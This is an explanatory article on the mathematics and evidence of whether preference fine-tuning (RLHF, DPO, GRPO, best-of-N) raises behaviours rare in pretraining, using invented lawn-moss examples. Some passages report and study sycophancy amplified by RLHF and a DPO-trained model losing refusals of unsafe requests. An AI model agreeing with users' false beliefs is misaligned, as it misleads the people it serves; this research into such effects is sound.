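# Whether preference fine-tuning surfaces behaviours that are rare in pretraining data

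## What are preference fine-tuning and a rare behaviour?

Preference fine-tuning is one of the later stages in training a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A model first learns to predict a very large amount of text. Developers then collect judgements about which of its answers are better, and train it to make answers like those more likely. The judgements first came from paid raters, though Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, notes that much of the feedback now comes from other AI models. This stage mostly changes the style of answers, such as their tone, layout, length and how warmly they open.

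A body of text that large contains nearly every manner of writing and a great range of opinion, much of it in small amounts. The question is whether preference fine-tuning surfaces some of the uncommon ones, and if so, which. Researchers have long hoped that it can. In explaining why to train on preferences, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a coding assistant ought to favour the "(potentially rare) high-quality coding ability present in its training data". They added that a model should know about a misconception that half the public holds without repeating it in half its answers. In both cases, the training data already contains the desired behaviour, but in the wrong proportion.

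### From web text to a chatbot

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model until it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text well from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of ..." Its training text contains many quizzes, so more questions are a plausible continuation.

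In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue the same next-token training on a much smaller set of questions paired with example answers. After this stage, the same prompt gets "The capital of France is Paris." Most later models use a recipe derived from the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that recipe, which used about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors for SFT.

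Preference fine-tuning comes next. Suppose the SFT model, asked several times for the capital of France, answers "Paris." once and "The capital of France is Paris, which is also its largest city." another time. Raters see both answers and pick one. If they mostly pick the longer answer, training makes answers like it more probable, on this prompt and on others, without changing the model's knowledge of French geography.

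OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of those answers came from the SFT model. If a rare way of answering never appeared among the samples, raters never saw it, and training could make it more likely only through its similarity to answers they did see.

Training recipes have since grown longer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the recipe for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining is followed by two more rounds of general training, then SFT, preference fine-tuning, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs, replaces the rater. This last stage uses much of the same machinery as preference fine-tuning but is not preference training, and results from one may not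 carry over to the other. The order of the stages also varies. Apertus 1.5, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), goes through reinforcement learning before it trains on preference pairs.

### What the training maximises

To train on comparisons, developers need to turn them into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

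P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point gap raises it to 88%. The reward model is a language model, often a copy of the SFT model, that developers have modified to output a single score. They train it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a prompt x with winning response y_w and losing response y_l, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

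*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states that this approach assumes that only differences in score matter and that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. Real raters violate both assumptions. The score also omits information about disagreement. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer one style, that style scores about one point higher, but the score does not record who the other 27 were or how much they minded.

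With a reward model in hand, training looks for a new model π that does well on the following:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers π gives. The second is a charge for moving away from π_ref, the reference model, which is normally the model that preference training started from. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers sampled from π. Take an answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand tries and the new model once in ten. Its probability has risen a hundredfold, the logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, and so each time the new model gives that answer it pays 4.6β. An answer whose probability has not moved costs nothing. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to where it began. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge: the reward model is only reliable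 on text like the text it was trained on, and without some restraint the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. (The problem has an exact solution, in which reward multiplies the reference model's probabilities.)

Three procedures dominate in practice:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, samples answers from the current model, compares each reward with the reward that a second network predicted, and moves the probabilities up or down in small, capped steps.
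- GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second network. It draws a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) has no separate reward model and draws no samples as it trains. It takes a fixed set of pairs and raises the preferred answer against the rejected one, measuring both relative to the reference model.

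PPO and GRPO are on-policy because they learn from answers the model has just produced, while DPO in its basic form is offline. Rare answers cause different problems for GRPO and DPO. In GRPO with a verifiable reward, a group in which every answer fails provides no learning signal, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains. Most groups fail this way when the right answer is very rare. DPO's implied reward is β times the log of the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability, and Raheja and Pochhi warn that this reward is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small.

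### The starting point is usually the SFT model

In the standard recipe, π_ref is the SFT model, not the model that came out of pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measured their penalty from the SFT model, and Rafailov and colleagues did the same when they had one. SFT has already changed how often the model produces different behaviours. The run of further quiz questions, a natural continuation for the base model, has nearly vanished, and the tidy full-sentence reply, which the base model might give only occasionally, has become normal. So a behaviour that is common on the web may be rare by the time preference training starts, or the reverse.

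However, one line of Olmo 3 models skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model, they first trained a reference model on the preferred answers alone, so part of the shift towards those answers happened before DPO began. Some recipes omit the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models on mathematics with an automatic checker. Even then, the starting model generates the first answers that training selects from.

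### Rare in what?

"Rare in pretraining data" can refer to several different properties, as this invented example with made-up figures shows. Someone asks a model, "How do I get rid of the moss in my lawn?", and we watch for three behaviours: advice to leave the moss alone, sarcasm, and a numbered list of steps.

| Behaviour | Share of all pretraining documents | Base model, plain question | SFT model, plain question | SFT model, particular prompt |
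|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to keep the moss | 0.0001% | 20% | 1% | 70%, if the asker gardens for wildlife |
| Sarcasm | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 60%, if the asker wants a joke about the lawn |
| Numbered steps | 2% | 5% | 80% | 1%, if the asker wants one sentence |

Advice to keep the moss is very rare in the documents because hardly any of them concern moss. Among those that do, a fifth recommend keeping it, and the base model gives that advice a fifth of the time when asked about moss. The contractors who write the SFT examples treat gardening questions as requests for a procedure, and training on these examples reduces the advice to one answer in a hundred. But when the question includes a clause about wildlife, the model usually gives the advice. A low rate on plain questions can therefore mean either that the model barely has a behaviour or that the behaviour isn't its default, and the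 last column shows which.

The number of documents that show a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how often it will appear during preference training. Sarcasm is fifty thousand times as common as moss-keeping in the imaginary corpus, but only a tenth as common in the SFT model's answers.

Amplification here means a rise in a behaviour's probability above its base rate, and suppression means a fall below it. The base rate is measured on the model just before preference fine-tuning, which is usually the SFT model, not the base model. If preference training raises the rate of moss-keeping advice from 1% to 5%, it amplifies the behaviour fivefold. But the base model gave the advice 20% of the time, so a researcher who compared only the base and finished models would correctly report that training as a whole had suppressed it. That comparison doesn't show what the preference stage did.

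### Elicitation or creation

Creation would be a stronger effect, in which the model gains a behaviour it could not produce before. But a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any string of words, so strictly speaking there is almost nothing it could not produce.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a practical test. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can in practice produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Training that makes behaviours inside that set more reliable is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. Within the set, they distinguish basins, where the behaviour appears under ordinary sampling, from tails, where it appears only across many samples. Behaviours beyond these are behind barriers, such as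 a long proof in which every step is improbable and one mistake ruins the rest. To look for evidence of elicitation, one can sample the model more heavily before post-training and check whether it already shows the behaviour.

The proposal is useful, but whether a behaviour counts as accessible depends on how many answers are sampled. A behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand answers is accessible to a researcher who draws a hundred thousand, but practically inaccessible to a training run that draws sixteen per prompt. Li and Liu accept this, and call accessible support a diagnostic concept without a unique way to measure it. They also define accessibility relative to the base model, so a behaviour that SFT has nearly erased can count as accessible even if it never appears in the SFT model's samples during preference fine-tuning.

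*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a related idea more exact. For any number N, it measures the share of answers in the data that are at least N times less likely under the model than in the data. The smaller this share, the better the model's coverage. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, and the paper proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for this method to work. The paper studies tasks with a right answer, not human preferences, but one of its findings bears on rarity in general. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the model's average fit to the data kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. A base model can therefore get better at prediction overall while getting worse at covering uncommon answers, which is one more reason not to infer its behaviour from its training documents.

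For styles and opinions, most of the interesting cases look like elicitation. An ordinary model will produce sarcasm, bullet points and some unpopular opinions within a few thousand samples. Lambert has long described post-training (everything after pretraining) as amplifying valuable behaviours in the base model, although in his textbook he now expects that view to hold only for lighter training recipes, as developers spend ever more computing power on reinforcement learning. It is harder to tell whether a skill has been elicited or newly learned. In his Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he says that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new, and that it is often safer to assume the model encountered it in pretraining.

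### Why so few models can settle it

Researchers can often only assume that a behaviour is rare in pretraining data, because most developers do not publish their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that training data was one of the subjects they disclosed least about. The average overall transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

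Models that anyone can download are not much better in this respect. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases. Of the 27 that offered the model's weights but little else, 23 stated how much text went into pretraining, but none of the 27 gave an adequate breakdown of the text by domain or enough information for an outsider to reconstruct it. For these models, the first column of the moss table stays blank. Sometimes the second column does too. Alibaba never released the base model of Qwen 3 32B (*Olmo 3*, 2025), so nobody outside the company can measure what SFT changed.

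Olmo, Marin and Apertus are the main exceptions. Their developers publish data from every stage of training, and the Olmo 3 release also includes every checkpoint. Even with these models, someone has to count how often a behaviour appears in the data. Only three of the 14 fully open releases in Islam and Zaman's audit documented their mix of domains to the required standard. To find every passage that recommends keeping the moss in such a large corpus, a researcher has to use an automatic classifier and accept its mistakes. A cleaner method, which a few groups have used, is to train a small model from scratch on text whose composition the researchers choose.

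## How far can the training objective raise a rare response?

In principle, a response that the reference model gives once in a million tries can become half of all answers in the exact solution of the training objective. Whether it does depends mainly on how strongly raters prefer it and on β.

### The exact solution

Take a single prompt x, and suppose that training can set the probability of every possible answer freely, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is then

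Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where both sums run over all answers y and log is the natural logarithm. Since r is the same thing as β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the two sums merge into one:

−β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The bottom of that fraction is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that its values don't add up to 1. Call their total Z(x) and divide by it:

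π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective now equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* maximises the objective.

In the ideal model, each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) explains that PPO and GRPO approach this solution by following gradients of the objective, while DPO fits the model to it directly. An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) notes that this limit holds for any finite KL divergence, but language models give almost every string a nonzero probability.

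### A prior and some evidence

The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat it as actual Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior.

In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose a model gives a rude reply nine times in ten and a polite one one time in ten, and the rude reply has a 10% chance of counting as inoffensive while the polite one has a 90% chance. At β = 1, the weights are 0.9 × 0.1 for the rude reply and 0.1 × 0.9 for the polite one, so the evidence exactly offsets the prior and the two replies end up equally common.

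At β = 0.1, exp(r/β) is the tenth power of exp(r), so the reward acts like evidence counted ten times. Even moderate evidence can then overturn a very lopsided prior. With no KL penalty, the prior has no effect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best model would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

They also admit that the Bayesian account leaves some things unexplained, such as an earlier finding by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic that average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

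### The odds of a rare answer

Comparing two answers a and b removes Z(x), which is the same for both:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer a. This gives a simple rule:

new odds = reference odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives an equivalent result and reports that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

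Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one of which the reference model gives once in a million tries. If 80% of raters prefer the rare answer, p/(1 − p) is 4, and at β = 0.1 the factor is 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. The rare answer rises to about 51%. If only 60% prefer it, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the answer rises only to about one in 17,000. At 50% nothing changes, and at 40% the answer becomes about 58 times rarer.

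The table gives the share of raters who must prefer a rare answer for it to reach one half.

| Base rate | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 67% | 52% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 80% | 53% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999999% | 89% | 55% |

Making an answer a thousand times rarer raises the reward gap it needs by β × 6.9, which is only 0.69 points at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the required majorities are so slim that a small error in the reward model could decide which answer wins. These figures assume that rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale. The solution depends on rewards and β only through their ratio, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β, and two teams' values of β are comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale.

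SFT matters here because it sets the reference odds. In the invented lawn example, the base model recommended keeping the moss 20% of the time and the SFT model 1%. If 60% of raters prefer that advice to the alternative and β is 0.1, the advice's frequency rises to 94% from the base model's rate but only 37% from the SFT model's. If 80% prefer it, the frequency rises to more than 99.9% from either starting rate.

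### When the reward is a pass or a fail

Verifiable rewards are usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ideal model's odds of a correct answer are then exp(1/β) times the reference model's, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. If the reference model is right once in a million tries, the ideal model is right about 2% of the time. A preference shared by 73% of raters has the same effect, because it also corresponds to a one-point reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley-Terry rewards have no upper limit, so a near-unanimous preference can raise an answer's odds further than a verifiable reward can.

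When correct answers all earn the same reward, the objective does not make the rare ones more common relative to the others. If a model solves a problem by algebra a hundred times as often as by geometry, and both solutions earn a reward of 1, the ratio stays at a hundred to one, though both can become more common as wrong solutions become rarer. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β does not change this, because it only magnifies differences in reward. A learned preference reward will rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so preference fine-tuning can change their ratio.

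Developers can also change the objective. Matrenok and colleagues study one that rewards a model for getting at least one of k attempts right. For a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand tries, their equation gives an ideal success rate at β = 0.5 of 0.7% under the ordinary objective and 14% under the version with four attempts. At β = 0.1, the order reverses, with 96% under the ordinary objective and 45% under the other. Once at least one of the four attempts usually succeeds, raising the success rate further adds little reward, so the four-attempt objective puts more weight on difficult problems and less on ones the model can already solve.

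### What it costs to make a rare event certain

The KL penalty also applies when training raises the probability of a whole class of answers, such as all the sarcastic ones. One way to make the class certain is to remove every other answer and scale up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no other model confined to the class has as small a KL divergence from the original. If the class had probability q, each remaining answer becomes 1/q times as likely, so the KL divergence is log(1/q). This is 6.9 for a class with a probability of one in a thousand, 13.8 for one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion.

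At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for moving entirely to a one-in-a-million answer is 1.38 points of reward, almost exactly the reward gap that an 80% majority produces. Moving entirely to the rare answer is then about as good as leaving the model unchanged, and the ideal model does better than either by splitting its answers roughly evenly. The split has a KL divergence of only 6.2, less than half the 13.8 for a complete move. More generally, *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that the ideal model's exponential form gives the lowest KL divergence for any given average reward.

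Developers normally report a model's KL as a single average over prompts, so a large change on a few prompts can have little effect on the figure. If a behaviour only comes up on one prompt in a hundred, training could raise its probability on those prompts from one in a million to certainty and add just 0.14 nats to the average. A model can therefore look close to its reference model overall and still behave very differently on one topic.

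### From single answers to behaviours

Sarcastic answers do not all earn the same reward, so the rule for two answers needs extending. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, do this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their theorems hold for any behaviour. Their β is the inverse of the one in the KL penalty, so a large value in their paper means a weak penalty. With β as the strength of the penalty, their first theorem becomes

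change in the behaviour's rate = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Here g is 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and the covariance is over answers sampled from the reference model. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that exp(r/β) is higher on average for answers with the behaviour than for answers without it.

If the reference model shows the behaviour at rate q, the change is also equal to

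q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over answers with the behaviour and m₀ is the average over the rest. The product q(1 − q) is 0.25 for a behaviour in half of all answers and about 0.001 for one in a thousand. This is why rare behaviours hardly move at first. Suppose that answers with the behaviour score one point higher on average and that β is 10, a very strong penalty. The common behaviour goes from 50% to about 52.5%, and the rare one from 0.1% to about 0.11%. Proportionally, the rare behaviour has grown twice as much. But a researcher who sampled 5,000 answers from each model would expect to see it five times before training and five and a half times after.

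Growth becomes much more dramatic as β falls. Take again the one-in-a-million answer that 80% of raters prefer. Its share in the ideal model is

- 4 in a million at β = 1
- 1 in a thousand at β = 0.2
- 51% at β = 0.1
- all but about one answer in a million at β = 0.05.

Nearly all of the visible change happens between β = 0.2 and β = 0.05. A rare behaviour could therefore go unnoticed in one training run and dominate in another with a somewhat smaller penalty. The behaviour need not rise as sharply during a single run, because β measures the penalty rather than training time.

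The average of exp(r/β) also depends heavily on the highest rewards, and increasingly so as β falls. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the direction of the change. To illustrate, suppose that every numbered list of steps for removing moss earns a reward of 1. Among the other answers, one in a thousand is a witty defence of moss that earns 3, and the rest earn 0. Lists have a much higher average reward than the other answers, and at β = 1 their share of answers grows. Below about β = 0.29 it shrinks. At β = 0.1, even if the SFT model gives lists 80% of the time, the witty defence makes up more than 99.9% of the ideal model's answers. A tiny number of very high-reward answers can therefore make a behaviour rarer even when its average reward is higher than that of the alternatives. Those answers may earn high rewards because they are good, or because the reward model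 overrates them.

A behaviour can also win most comparisons and still become rarer. Shapira and colleagues prove that a few terrible answers are enough to cause this. Suppose 95% of sarcastic answers beat a plain one in 60% of comparisons, while the other 5% are so cruel that they win one comparison in ten thousand. Sarcastic answers win 57% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of plain answers, so training with a large β makes them rarer. Training with a small β makes them more common, because the model can keep the better sarcastic answers and drop the cruel ones.

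Shapira and colleagues also tested whether reward gaps predict the direction of change. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. They then sampled replies from an SFT model and kept the highest-scoring one for each question. As they drew more samples, agreement became more common on questions where it had the higher average reward and less common on the others. This is good evidence that reward gaps predict the direction, though it comes from selecting among samples, not training. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart, but they report that comparison only for all questions combined.

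### Picking the best of N answers

That procedure is best-of-N selection, which changes a model's answers without changing the model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that it returns a particular answer y:

F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same reward, F(y) − F⁻(y) is the reference probability of y, and the highest-scoring of N draws is y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. Raising two numbers between 0 and 1 to the power N can widen the gap between them by a factor of at most N, so selection can make an answer at most N times as common. This is because an answer must be drawn before it can be selected, and it has only N chances to be drawn.

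This is a much tighter limit than the KL penalty imposes. With N = 16, a one-in-a-million answer can reach a probability of at most 16 in a million, even if every rater prefers it to everything else. Raising that to one half would take about 693,000 draws per prompt. Selection uses only the ranking, so an answer that narrowly beats all the others does just as well as one that wins by a wide margin.

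Beirami and colleagues also show that log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula researchers had often used for the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model, is an upper bound rather than an exact value. If the reference model has two equally likely answers, for instance, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large N is. The bound is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, far below the 13.8 needed to make a one-in-a-million event certain.

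A better selection rule would still need good coverage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that coverage also limits related methods when the reward model is imperfect.

This limit applies to one round, but developers can train on the winners and then select again. Meta, for example, used best-of-N answers to fine-tune Llama 2. Five rounds with N = 16 allow a factor of up to 16⁵, the same 1,048,576 as before. If the model learned the winners' distribution perfectly each time, the probability of a top-scoring answer would rise from one in a million to about 65%. But in the first round that answer would appear for only about one prompt in 62,500, so a real run could easily finish the round with no examples to learn from.

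### What the formula leaves out

The closed-form solution π* is the best possible model for the objective, but training may not reach it, and a network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to represent it. Dymetman illustrates the consequences with a verifiable reward and five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in nearly their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. For β below about 0.06, the second candidate scores higher on the objective. If these are the only two models within reach, training with a small β favours the one that nearly eliminates two of the correct answers, whereas π* would have preserved even the rarer ones.

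Some recipes for verifiable rewards omit the KL penalty. Without it, any mixture of correct answers is in theory equally good, even one that always gives the same answer, so the objective no longer determines which correct answers become more likely. Other developers limit the KL divergence by stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the Bayesian result strictly holds in that case, and treats it only as suggestive of what happens in practice. DPO has a related weakness because, according to Raheja and Pochhi, it enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, so nothing actively keeps the model close to the reference during training.

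The reward is also idealised. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparison data, but a real reward model's scores are guesses for any kind of answer that raters hardly ever saw. For a one-in-a-million response, the p in the odds formula is usually such a guess.

Finally, the derivation assumes that training on one prompt leaves the answers to all others unchanged. In a real network, the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, so rewarding numbered steps for lawn care can also make them more common in replies about a bereavement, even if no rater ever compared answers to such a message. The covariance on the bereavement prompt would not predict that change, because the reward that caused it was given to answers about lawn care.

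## Can training find a response the model almost never gives?

The exact solution in the previous section assigns a new probability to every possible answer, including answers nobody has ever seen. On-policy methods such as PPO and GRPO learn only from the answers they sample, so they can raise the probability of an unsampled answer only indirectly, through its resemblance to sampled ones.

### How long the search takes

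Suppose a training run draws eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts, or 800,000 answers in total. If the model gives a certain kind of response once in a million tries, the run will produce 0.8 of them on average. The chance of seeing none is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^800,000, or about e^−0.8, which is 45%, so the chance of seeing at least one is 55%. For a 95% chance of at least one, the developers would have to draw about three million answers. A response that the model gives once in a thousand tries would appear about 800 times in the same run.

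Preference fine-tuning with a reward model also involves an earlier search, because raters have to see a kind of answer before the reward model can learn what they think of it. InstructGPT's raters saw four to nine answers per prompt, or between 132,000 and 297,000 in total. Even if all of these had come from the SFT model, the chance that they included a response it gives once in a million times would be between 12% and 26%.

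Now suppose that the response does turn up, in a GRPO group of eight, and that an automatic check passes it and fails the other seven. GRPO converts each reward r into an advantage, which sets how hard training pushes that answer up or down:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO gives a successful answer more weight when fewer answers in its group succeed. If one of eight answers passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the passing answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If four of the eight had passed, each passing answer would have got an advantage of 1.

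But 2.65 is also the largest advantage any answer can get in a group of eight, whatever its reward, because the maximum is the square root of one less than the group size. A reward model might score a rare answer fifty points above its neighbours, and the advantage would still be 2.65. Huge reward gaps can make a rare answer much more likely in the exact solution, but they have no such effect in a single GRPO update.

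Each update is also small. GRPO stops raising an answer's probability once it has grown by a set proportion, typically 20%. If every hit made a one-in-a-million response 20% more likely, the response would need 72 hits to reach a probability of one half. The first hit would take a million draws on average, the second about 833,000, and all 72 about six million, most of them spent waiting for the first dozen hits. This is a rough model. GRPO applies the cap to each token separately, so a long answer can move further in one update, and training on similar answers may also raise or lower the response's probability.

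### Rare successes that training passes over

Even when training samples and rewards a rare success, that success may not become more likely. *Rewarding the Unlikely* reports this for GRPO on formal mathematics, where the program Lean checks each proof and the reward is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. Andre He, Daniel Fried and Sean Welleck started from a model that could already prove many theorems and trained it on 9,600 more, with 32 attempts at each. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with success probability p, the expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for a large k depends mostly on the problems the model rarely solves.

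On 200 theorems held out from training, GRPO clearly improved results when the model had up to 16 attempts. With several hundred attempts, the trained model did worse than the model it started from.

To find out why, they took the correct proofs sampled during training on the first 800 problems, ranked them by their probability under the starting model, and checked which had become more likely by the end. The proofs that started out most likely usually had, but the least likely almost never had, even though they had been rewarded too. Nothing in the GRPO objective explains this effect, which the researchers call rank bias. If anything, a rare proof should be easier to promote, since a 20% increase in a tiny probability takes very little away from other answers. The researchers suspect the bias comes from how the optimiser updates the network. They saw it again in a toy problem with 128 possible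 actions and a two-layer network, but they did not establish the cause.

Their remedy is an "unlikeliness reward", which reduces the reward for a correct proof if the model already found it likely. At the strength they used, the likeliest attempt in a group gets about 0.75 if it is correct, the least likely gets close to 1, and wrong proofs still get 0. They also tried taking more gradient steps on each batch. The first steps bring the common proofs up to the cap, and the later ones then act mainly on rare proofs. The untrained model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 training theorems within its 32 attempts, a model undergoing ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and one with both changes solved 8,065, though it did slightly worse with one or two attempts. Raising the KL penalty fivefold on its own prevented the decline at high k but improved results little, which makes sense, because the penalty helps preserve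 rare answers without making them more likely.

Penalising wrong answers may keep a model's answers more varied than rewarding correct ones does. *CoRPO* (2025) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which penalising wrong answers alone improved pass@k at every k, while rewarding only correct answers reduced diversity. Penalising a common mistake shifts probability to the model's other possible answers, including correct ones it has not yet sampled.

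### Giving the model the rare answer

Offline training does not rely on the model to produce the rare response itself. If developers want a coding assistant to use an elegant but unusual solution, they can ask an expert to write it, pair it with an ordinary one, and train on the pair with DPO. DPO weights each pair by how far the model is from ranking it correctly relative to the reference model. At the start of training, that weight is one half for every pair, whether the preferred answer has a probability of 50% or one in a million.

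DPO can still miss its aim, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. For one pair, the loss is −log σ(m), where

m = β × [log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))]

Suppose raters prefer keeping the moss in a lawn to treating it with iron sulphate. Here are two ways training could change an imaginary model's answers.

| Answer | Before training | Result A | Result B |
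|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the moss (preferred) | 1% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Use iron sulphate (rejected) | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| Anything else | 79% | 70% | 98.5% |

In result A, the preferred answer becomes ten times as common and the rejected one stays the same. In result B, the preferred answer becomes half as common and the rejected one falls to a twentieth of its former rate. The ratio of preferred to rejected grows tenfold in both, so at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585 either way. The loss does not depend on the third row, where most of the probability goes in result B.

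In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. They list six earlier papers that observed it and show that it can happen even with one prompt and one-token answers. Their prompts ask whether the model agrees with a statement, so this is some of the most relevant evidence on opinions. They first trained three small models with SFT on the preferred answers, then with DPO on one prompt at a time, and averaged the results over ten prompts.

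When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, while the probability of "Yes" rose. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. In some cases the shift was harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" gained the lost probability.

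Their explanation is that a model represents similar answers in similar ways. "No" and "Never" both express negation, so when training pushes towards one and away from the other, the push towards negation largely cancels out, leaving the difference between the two words. A token whose representation points in that direction can become more likely even if it means the opposite of both. They use the model's internal representations to derive a measure of similarity that identifies which pairs will cause the most displacement.

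The effect also appeared in a realistic task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented this drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

Training against the rejected answer may also make rare responses rarer. A language model turns scores into probabilities, and when training lowers the probability of one option, the scores of the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely option therefore gains most, and an option with a probability of 1% gains very little. If the rejected answer was already unlikely, lowering its probability frees little for the others, and the rise of the most likely option makes the rest less likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent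 Systems* (2026) describes this "squeezing effect" as draining probability from every response except the most confident one. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits the discovery to Ren and Sutherland and treats it as the same phenomenon as likelihood displacement.

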